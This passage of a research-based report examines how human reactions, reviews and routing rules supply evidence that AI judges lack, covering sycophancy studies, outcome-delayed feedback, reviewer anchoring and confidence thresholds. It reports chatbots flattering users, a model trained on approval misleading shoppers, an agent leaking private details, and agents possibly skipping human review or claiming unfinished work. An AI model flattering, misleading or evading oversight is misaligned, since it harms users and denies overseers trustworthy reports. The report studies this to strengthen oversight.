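A person's reaction is evidence about their own experience. To use it as evidence that an output is correct, safe or beneficial, a developer also needs a reason to think the person would have reacted differently to a worse output. For example, when the furniture shop's customer gives five stars to the reply announcing her refund, she knows no more than the AI judge about whether the refund went through.

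### Liking the answer and benefiting from it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided either with that person or with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or didn't.

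The table compares flattering replies with unflattering ones in two of the experiments. The quality ratings come from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

| Effect of flattery | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

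Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less inclined to apologise. The case that this is harmful is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders agreed on who was at fault, than for the real ones, where some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later reconciled.

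People seem to know roughly what they are getting from a flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, participants rated an affirming chatbot above a neutral one for emotional support but not for information, a difference that a single question about preference would not have shown.

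The same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Users of the affirming chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Flattering advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investment and forecasting problems. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Of the 249 researchers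 surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot flatter users even more, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one rather than with no chatbot. A flattering chatbot can be worse than a candid one and still better than none. The subject probably matters too, since people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a forecasting problem.

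People's ratings may not even predict their own behavior. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

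### Ratings before and after the outcome

In 2024, researchers found that training a model on human approval can make evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible remedy, asking people for feedback only after they have seen how things turned out.

The team trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from a larger language model playing the customer. For one version, the simulated customer gave feedback as soon as it had decided what to buy. For the other, it first learned from a simulation how the purchase had turned out.

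Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. Every shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the full product details. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers also scored each decision: −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

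| Feedback used in training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Average decision score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. First ratings correlated with the decision score among people who used the second, more truthful chatbot, but there was no detectable correlation among those who used the first, misleading one. A developer who has only the ratings can't tell whether they correlate with the decision score.

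This was an easy case for the remedy, because the requirement was clear and participants learned the outcome within minutes. Both chatbots also used a small, old model and were trained on a simulated customer's feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much real customers' ratings would have distorted the first chatbot's behavior.

Evidence from real use is less clear-cut. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged those in which Claude might have been encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgments on the user's behalf or taking over personal decisions. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

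Some conversations showed signs that the risk had become real. For example, some users sent a romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it. Thumbs-up rates were below average when users had adopted Claude's moral judgments or acted on its scripts, but stayed above average when users had come to hold false beliefs.

No user in this analysis rated the same advice twice, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The ratings were also low partly because the signs used to identify users who had acted often included expressions of regret. Anthropic also points out that people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

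The exception for false beliefs suggests that asking people later has a limit. The shoppers lowered their ratings because the researchers told them what they had really bought. If a chatbot persuades someone of a conspiracy theory, they may never get such a correction and could rate the conversation just as highly a year later.

### Doctors who approved faulty drafts

Many organisations rely on a person to approve what an AI system has written. That approval is also a reaction, and its value depends on whether the person would have noticed a mistake.

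Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

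The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since they missed the error in more drafts than that, they must also have edited some and left the error in.

If the doctors fixed a third of the planted errors and added none of their own, their review cut the share of replies with an error from 22% to about 15%. But a patient who is told that a doctor has checked a reply would probably expect far fewer errors.

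These figures are rough because they come from 20 doctors and four errors, and people do much better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People may catch more of these errors because a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's mistaken reply can read well.

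It is also unclear whether people share AI judges' weakness at catching omissions. *For the record* suggests they may. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro's team in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. If that result holds up, doctors and AI judges could each catch some of what the other misses, even though neither catches most omissions.

### Seeing the machine's verdict first

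A common way to add human oversight to an AI judge is to show a reviewer the judge's score and ask for corrections. This can cause *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw the system's assessment first and then had to confirm or change it. They usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. Reviewers who are overloaded or short of time also tend to rely too much on the machine.

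Anchoring can make a poor AI judge look good. Suppose a judge gets 10 verdicts in 100 wrong. An independent reviewer notices 6 of the mistakes and agrees with the other 94 verdicts. An anchored reviewer notices only 1 and agrees with 99. The judge's measured agreement with people is higher in the second case because the reviewer missed more mistakes. If the developer then uses the anchored reviewer's corrections to improve the judge, the 9 mistakes the reviewer accepted become examples of correct verdicts.

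The simplest remedy is to have people grade before they see the machine's score. However, the New Hampshire article points out that grading long answers against a complicated rubric is slow and tiring, and that people interpret the rubric differently or overlook things. Their criteria may also shift as they see more examples. Independent verdicts are therefore free of the machine's influence but still noisy, as those of METR's maintainers were.

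### Approving messages that leak private information

Doing the task yourself first doesn't guarantee a careful review either. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people wrote a message based on a fictional scenario and then compared it with an AI agent's version. Every version by the agent disclosed something that it arguably should have kept private. In two of the six scenarios, the agent revealed the user's own personal information, mentioning money troubles to colleagues in one and sharing detailed travel plans in a public post in the other. In the other four, it exposed other people's information or confidential work matters, such as a patient's progress in therapy.

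Participants chose between their own message and the agent's before the survey mentioned privacy, and 48% either preferred the agent's or said that both were good. The researchers then listed each disclosure and asked participants how harmful it was. By their standards, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in their own messages. It would have risen to 38.4% if they had sent the agent's message whenever they preferred it, and to 55.0% if they had also sent it whenever they said both were good.

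Most participants judged the messages on other grounds, such as personal tone or catchy wording. Only 28.3% chose their own, less revealing message and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others also chose the less revealing message, but apparently by luck.

Zhang and colleagues picked scenarios in which the agent had leaked information, so the results don't show how often agents do this. Participants might also have taken more care with their own secrets than with a fictional person's. And a disclosure may seem more harmful when a researcher has just singled it out.

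Still, participants could assess the disclosures once they saw them listed, which suggests that an approval screen should point out sensitive details. A person or program would first have to find those details. A list also directs attention to known kinds of fault, perhaps away from others.

### Who the reader thinks wrote it

Reactions can also depend on information unrelated to the quality being judged. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, with GPT-4's version of each. In the study, 556 people and 13 AI models judged which version better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

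| Who chose | AI version chosen, no labels | AI version chosen, correct labels | AI version chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models were more biased than people on average, so a developer who replaced human raters with an AI judge to remove this bias would probably make it worse.

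The labels that attributed a passage to a human gave Queneau's name, and a famous author's name may have had its own effect. Haverals and Martin ruled this out for the models by repeating the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", which produced a similar bias, but they didn't run this version with people.

Removing the labels is the obvious remedy, although readers may still guess the author from the style. Whether a developer should remove them depends on what the developer wants to learn. If a reader enjoys a poem less after learning that a program wrote it, her disappointment is real, and a publisher deciding whether to sell AI-written poetry would want to know about it. But that reaction doesn't help a developer decide which of two passages is better Cockney, because the words are the same whoever wrote them.

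## How should oversight decide which cases need evidence from people?

Careful review takes time, and even careful reviewers miss a lot, so developers have to choose which outputs people look at. *Routing* means deciding, case by case, whether a model or a person judges an output and what evidence each of them gets. It makes more sense to start from where the missing evidence is, but many routing systems start from how confident the judge is.

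### Fill the cheap gaps first

For each kind of defect, a developer can ask three questions in order:

1. Is the evidence already on record? If so, give it to the judge.
2. Does somebody know it without having written it down? If so, ask them, record the answer and give that to the judge.
3. Does the evidence appear only when a person uses the output, or is it something people notice but can't explain? If so, a person has to read or use the output.

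At the furniture shop, the payment log and a note about the slow supplier fill the first two gaps. The shop needs real readers for the third, the customer's misreading. The shop should also test the judge on some known defects to confirm that it now catches them.

Asking a person for a missing fact can be better than asking for a verdict. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a model that predicts from a patient's vital signs and a doctor who predicts from what the patient says about past illnesses. A system that picks either the model or the doctor for each patient never combines the two kinds of information. If the doctor passes the history to the model instead, the model can use both, and its predictions become perfect in the paper's constructed example. Real doctors can read vital signs too, so they would lose less by deciding alone. Still, the shop will probably learn more by asking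 the warehouse staff how long spare legs take than by asking whether a reply looks all right.

### Routing by confidence

The usual way to choose cases for review is to pick those the judge is least sure about. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version of this method with a statistical guarantee. The judge picks the better of two answers, and its choice is meant to match the one most people would make.

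Models are poor at stating their own confidence. When GPT-4-turbo judged pairs of chatbot answers, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues therefore estimate confidence by simulating several human annotators. They show the model a few choices that one real annotator made, ask it to judge the new pair, and repeat this with other annotators' choices. The confidence is

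c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from annotator j)

Here x is the question with its two answers, y is a possible verdict and N is the number of simulated annotators. If five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.7. This method cut the average gap to just under 10 points.

The system then needs a threshold λ above which it accepts the judge's verdict. To set it, the researchers used about 500 pairs with human verdicts:

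1. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs above it.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for the small sample.
3. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.

Suppose the developer tolerates 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 pairs qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 300 pairs qualify and the judge disagrees on 27, or 9%. The upper bound is about 11.5%, so the developer keeps the previous threshold.

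The resulting guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. The guarantee itself can fail if the 500 pairs happen to be unrepresentative, and the researchers set the chance of this at no more than 10%. When a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a developer can send the case to a person.

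The method worked as promised on real chatbot conversations. With a target of 85% agreement with people, the system gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the 500 used to set the threshold, but it also held when the new answers came from different chatbots.

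*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) later improved on this by learning the confidence score from data, and it meets its targets more often. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices between more than two answers. In its simulations, as the number of answers grew, confidence became worse at predicting whether people would agree with the judge's top choice. But with 20 answers, it still predicted whether people's favourite would be among the judge's top three.

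### What confidence cannot find

The guarantee covers average agreement across accepted cases, so it doesn't ensure that the judge catches any particular kind of defect. The formula for c(x) uses only the judge's input, so two replies that give the judge the same input get the same confidence, and a fixed threshold accepts both or neither. The earlier argument about identical inputs therefore applies to routing as well as verdicts.

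Suppose a judge with a tolerance of 10% accepts 1,000 replies announcing refunds, but 50 of the refunds failed. Those errors are 5% of the replies, so the judge can still be within its guarantee. If the people who supplied the 500 verdicts also read only the messages, the failures wouldn't count as disagreements.

Low confidence does identify some cases where people disagree. In Jung and colleagues' tests, an average of 82% of human annotators chose the majority answer for pairs the system declined to judge, compared with 90% for pairs it judged. So confidence routing partly selects matters of taste, where another reviewer may just add another opinion.

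*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty due to real disagreement among experts from uncertainty due to the judge not knowing what experts think. Collecting more expert verdicts helps with the second kind but won't settle an item on which experts really disagree.

In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice, predicted the results of 100 rolls of each, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when it had no description and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally inaccurate. Choosing the least confident predictions for extra evidence was no better than choosing at random. The 91 may have reflected confidence that equal odds were the best guess for an unknown die. That would be reasonable, but a router that sends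 only low-confidence cases to people would skip these.

A second experiment used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Lail gave the system some of these labels and compared ways of choosing a tenth of the items to receive more labels. Choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2 units of error, and choosing by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so a developer could get nearly all the benefit without the statistical model.

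Other studies have also found that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every language model judge tested on prose without a reference answer was confident but barely better than chance. *System Switch* (2026) studied models making decisions in a game and passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. This worked better than passing on random decisions only when a model's confidence was related to its accuracy, which was not the case for the most accurate models without task training.

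*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the condition for confidence thresholds to work. For every increase in the threshold to maintain or improve accuracy, the system must be, on average, no more accurate on the cases newly excluded than on those kept. Doku found that this mostly held when a system had too little data about a case, but failed in a test on film recommendations where the data were out of date. In that test, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as a random score did.

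An AI judge's confidence may still help select cases when its input contains indirect clues to the missing evidence. A developer can test this by collecting that evidence for a random sample of outputs and checking whether defects are more common when the judge's confidence is low.

### Grouping cases that look the same to a model

An alternative is to look for groups of cases that models can't tell apart and ask whether experts can. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define a group S as indistinguishable to a class of models if, for every model f in the class,

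|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

X is what the models see, Y is the outcome (say, 1 for a defect and 0 for none) and α is now a small number close to zero. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a group no model's prediction helps much to identify which outputs are defective. In the simplest case, a group is all the outputs to which every available judge gives the same verdict.

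The next step is to check whether the expert's verdict, Ŷ, covaries with the outcome inside the group. If it does, the developer fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's verdict. Within the group,

error using the expert ≤ error of any model in the class − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

where error means average squared error. For example, suppose half the outputs in a group are defective and an expert gives the right verdict on 80% of the defective ones and 80% of the sound ones. With α at zero, a model can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which has an error of 0.25. The covariance between the expert's verdicts and the outcomes is 0.15, so using the expert lowers the error by 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, to 0.16. If the covariance were zero, the fitted line would ignore the expert and the developer could spend the reviews elsewhere.

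The method needs past cases that include the models' inputs, the expert's verdicts and the true outcomes. Forming the groups is easy with a few models, because the developer can sort cases by the models' predictions, but it gets difficult with a large and flexible class of models.

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, which eight AI models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But in a group of 148 patients for whom all eight models reported a collapse, the radiologists could identify some of the healthy lungs. The counts below are inferred from the published rates.

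| Who decides | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | Other patients cleared (of 42) | Correct overall (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The three radiologists clearly added information, but letting them decide would hardly have raised accuracy, and letting Radiologist 2 decide would have lowered it. They cleared some healthy patients but missed some collapsed lungs. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed collapse is than a false alarm. Answers were judged against the majority view of five other radiologists, which may have favoured these three.

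These radiologists had only the X-ray, as the models did, so their advantage came from skill rather than extra evidence, and a better model might remove it. The groups depend on which models the developer considers, so a developer who switches to a stronger judge should form them again. If experts still improve on the stronger judge, it becomes more likely that they have evidence the judge lacks.

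In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) used such groups to make routing rules for the 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding whose doctors knew more than the nine-fact score included. They sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. For each group, a rule could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules.

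One rule left one group of patients to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need to be in hospital, compared with 77% when doctors made every decision. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who did need to be there, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. A cautious rule automated decisions only for the 7.6% of patients at highest risk, and gave exactly the same results as the doctors because they had admitted all of those patients too. The researchers compared all the rules on the same 724 patients, so the rules with the best results would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

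### Putting a price on missing evidence

Covariance shows that an expert knows something useful, but not whether it is worth the cost of asking. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure the value of a new signal V to someone who already has a set of decisions D, such as a judge's verdicts:

value of V given D = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

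R is the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. The value is therefore the best average payoff with the signal minus the best average payoff without it.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent writes 100 replies that promise delivery by Friday. The judge passes all of them, but the supplier will miss the date for 40. A broken promise costs the shop £20, and holding a reply back to confirm the date costs £5. With only the judge's verdicts, the shop would lose an average of £8 a reply by sending them all and £5 by holding them all, so it should hold them all. If a warehouse worker told the shop which dates were realistic, it could hold only the 40 that would be late, and its average loss across all 100 would fall to £2 a reply. Her knowledge is therefore worth £3 a reply, and the shop should consult her if doing so costs less than that. If a broken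 promise also cost only £5, her knowledge would be worth nothing, because holding a reply would cost as much as breaking the promise.

To estimate this value from real data, Guo and colleagues train one program to predict the outcome from the existing decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the new signal. They choose the best action under each prediction and compare the average payoffs. The method needs past cases with the judge's verdict, the person's signal and the true outcome, and a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. Unlike the grouping method, it doesn't need the judge's full input.

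The team applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the true outcome so that radiologists weren't judged against their own readings. Radiologists' reports added value to the predictions of all five AI models tested, and the models added value to the reports.

A second test, on detecting faked videos, shows why this value is only an upper limit. An AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. When people made the final decision after seeing the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, so much of the value in those predictions was lost. A developer may do better to collect the person's evidence separately and combine it with the judge's verdict by a fixed rule.

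Both methods need experts' verdicts and true outcomes for the same cases, and a new product has neither. A developer who collects verdicts only on the cases the judge flags will never learn what people would have added to the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem in systems that learn how accurate a model is from selective and delayed human feedback. The simplest way to get a fair estimate of what people add is to send them some cases at random.

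### How to spend 100 reviews

Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs, and 100 of them have a defect that only users can notice. The developer can pay users to review 100 outputs. For now, we assume users notice every defect in the outputs they review.

If the judge's confidence is unrelated to these defects, the 100 outputs it is least confident about are no more likely to have them than a random 100. One in ten outputs has the defect, so reviewers find about 10.

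Now suppose earlier complaints have shown that the defect is common in one category, such as replies that tell customers to do a repair themselves. The category contains 200 of the outputs and 80 of the defects. Reviewing 100 of these outputs would find about 40 defects, four times as many for the same money.

But if the developer uses every review in that category, it learns nothing about the other 800 outputs, which contain the remaining 20 defects. If it moves 20 reviews to random checks among those 800, the 80 reviews left in the category find about 32 defects and the random checks find about 0.5, so the total falls from 40 to 32.5.

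Only the random checks can find defects outside the category, but 20 checks reveal little. They have about a 40% chance of finding even one defect. If they find none, the developer still can't rule out (at the usual 95% level) that the 800 outputs contain around 110 defects. After ten similar batches, the developer would have 200 random checks and would expect about five defects among them. That would suggest a rate of 2.5%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 6%, which is precise enough to notice if the known category no longer contains most of the defects.

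Categories go out of date. Doku trained classifiers to recognise cases that a recommendation model would get badly wrong. They scored about 0.71 on the data used to build them and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data that differed from it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer whose product or customers change quickly should therefore spend more on random checks than one whose outputs hardly change.

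The right number also depends on how bad an unknown defect could be. Each review moved out of the category means missing about 0.4 known defects. That is a small loss if the category contains confusing wording and the rest might include dangerous advice, but it is harder to justify if all the defects are equally minor.

### When reviewers miss things

Real reviewers miss some defects. If they catch only a third, about the share of planted errors that the doctors caught in AI drafts, the expected results are much lower.

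| Use of the 100 reviews | Defects among the reviewed outputs | Found by reviewers who catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident outputs | 10 | 3.3 |
| Known category only | 40 | 13.3 |
| 80 in the category, 20 at random elsewhere | 32.5 | 10.8 |

The ranking stays the same if reviewers are equally good in every part of the sample. With a fixed budget, having two people review each output finds fewer defects than having one. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would together catch five-ninths of the defects in the outputs they review, but they could cover only 50 outputs from the category, so they would find about 11 defects, compared with 13 for single reviews. Some double reviews are still useful because they give an idea of how much one reviewer misses.

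False alarms affect the random checks most, because sound outputs are most common there. If 2.5% of outputs are defective, and reviewers catch a third of the defects and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs, 200 random checks would produce about 12 flags, about 10 of them wrong. The reported defect rate would be nearly 6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, described earlier for automated checks, recovers the true rate on average if the developer knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. With so few flags, though, the corrected figure would be very uncertain.

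The choice of reviewers also matters. The shop's own staff know how its repairs work, so a sentence that confuses customers may be clear to them. Their recall for that defect could be close to zero, and paying for more staff reviews wouldn't help.

Routing a case to people can change how they review it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. A developer should therefore measure how well reviewers do on the cases they actually receive, shown with the same messages, because results from a separate test may be too optimistic.

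### When the person and the AI each know something

So far, the person has had the missing evidence and the judge has lacked it. Often each has something that the other lacks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model both as drawing on a common pool of clues. They define the overlap between the two as

λ = (AI's clues that the person already has) / (all of the AI's clues)

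If the overlap is low, combining the two can be very valuable. The researchers give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one examines a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it using separate evidence, the probability is 83%.

That calculation doesn't apply if the doctor and the AI read the same test result. A second flag then adds little, and the true probability stays close to 6.5%. People often treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation anyway. In the model, a person who makes this mistake can do worse with a weak AI than with none. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the judge is in a similar position. The reviewer should therefore get evidence that the judge didn't have, and know what the judge has seen.

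Amin and colleagues' pool also includes clues, such as some physical observations, that even a better AI can't get without an added sensor or other source of information.

In Amin's model, the AI passes on what it knows. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes an AI agent that must decide whether to involve a person. Only the agent knows how good its proposed action is, and only the person knows how much she values each result.

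Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the human operator can't see this. To her, the action is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, so the expected value is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

Because this is positive, she would let the robot go ahead. She would step in only if she thought the chance of danger was above 430 / (430 + 840), or about 34%.

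Suppose the robot can see that the shelf is about to collapse, and the operator has the authority to stop the robot's action. Asking her takes time valued at 100 points. If she treats the question as routine, her estimate stays at 30% and she approves the action. The robot can predict this, so it has no reason to ask, and the shelf collapses.

The problem disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe. The question then tells the operator what the sensors found, and she stops the action. The robot doesn't know whether this operator cares more about safety or speed, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop is greater than

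cost of asking / harm avoided = 100 / 840 ≈ 12%

In Tong's example, that chance is 50%. Across safe and unsafe shelves, the rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points per job compared with never asking.

An agent that asks too often undermines this arrangement. Suppose only 5% of shelves were unsafe and the robot asked about all of those and some of the safe ones. If it asked about more than roughly 10% of the safe shelves, the operator would estimate the chance of danger at below 34% when asked, and she would go back to approving everything. People can similarly stop paying attention to a judge that sends them a large share of harmless cases.

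Tong assumes that the robot and the operator want the same result and that the robot reads its sensors correctly. Real agents may not meet either condition. An agent might have a reason not to ask a person if it was trained to finish tasks quickly or if its reports claim work it hasn't done. A developer who lets agents decide when to involve people therefore still needs to check a random sample of the jobs they didn't ask about.

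## Which procedures collect the evidence that AI judges lack?

Evidence about a new version can come from tests before release, from early users while the release spreads, and from records of what happened afterwards. Testing before release exposes the fewest people to a fault but covers the fewest situations. Companies already use most of these procedures. Whether a procedure works often depends on details such as who can stop a launch and whether anyone follows up with users.

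### Open-ended testing before release

Staff or outside testers can use a new model for a few days and report anything that seems wrong, including faults that no test covers. OpenAI calls its version "vibe checks". The procedure mainly requires skilled people's time. Testers will probably miss rare faults, effects that build up over weeks, and problems that only affect people unlike them.

Some testers felt that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but their doubts had no formal weight. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

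OpenAI promised to start treating problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to list known limitations when it announces small updates.

If one tester is uneasy about a release, a short delay is more practical than letting that tester cancel it. During the delay, the tester could look for examples while colleagues who haven't heard the complaint try the model. If several of them notice the same problem, the company has much better evidence than a single impression. The company should also record doubts about releases that turned out fine, so it can learn how often such doubts are worth acting on.

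Outsiders can check only some of OpenAI's promises. Announcements are public, so anyone can see whether they list limitations. But unless OpenAI publishes the decision, outsiders can't tell whether a tester's doubts have stopped a launch. Users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar when it came out six months after the promises, so the checks still let some personality problems through. That doesn't show OpenAI broke its promises, since its testers may have missed the problem or thought it minor.

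### Human verdicts that come first

An independent test set is a collection of outputs that people grade before seeing any machine's score, so that the score doesn't anchor their grades. The developer adjusts the judge until it agrees well enough with those grades, then repeats the comparison later to see whether the judge has drifted. The graders also need any evidence that the judge lacks, such as the furniture shop's payment log.

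Measuring recall this way can take a lot of grading. If the set contains 20 defects and the judge finds 14, its measured recall is 70%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 100 defects and the same measured recall, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. If one output in 20 is defective, finding 100 defects means grading about 2,000 outputs. At five minutes each, that takes nearly 170 hours, not counting any second grading to check for mistakes.

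The University of New Hampshire article on human evaluation recommends instead that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer to each question must contain, and that a language model look for those pieces in large numbers of answers. Researchers have used versions of this method for more than two decades. An expert's list can be reused for every later version of the system. It also gives AI judges specific questions, which they handle better than open ones, as they did with omissions in medical notes.

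The article promotes research by the team that wrote it, and it reports no comparison of costs or accuracy. A list also covers only what the expert thought of. Graders' criteria tend to shift as they read outputs, so experts should probably look at some before they write the list.

### Practitioners and real users

In blinded practitioner review, a developer has people who do the work professionally accept or reject outputs without telling them who or what wrote each one. METR's study of software maintainers is a good model because it mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Without that baseline, METR would have blamed the AI's code for some rejections that came from the maintainers' ordinary strictness. The method produces verdicts, and also reasons if the developer pays for the time reviewers need to give them. It doesn't show what happens after the practitioner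 accepts the work.

A randomised trial can measure some of those later effects. The developer randomly assigns people to the new system, the old one or their usual methods, then compares what they decide or do. In the medical experiment with simulated and real patients, the largest loss was visible only in the participants' final answers.

Trials become expensive when the expected effect is small, because they need more people. If 44% of people choose the right care with the current system, a developer needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 54%, and about 1,560 in each to detect a rise to 49%. Trials of this size are too slow for every small update but reasonable for a major change to a medical product. They can still miss rare harms, since a harm that affects one person in 1,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of occurring in a group of 390.

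### NIST's combined test

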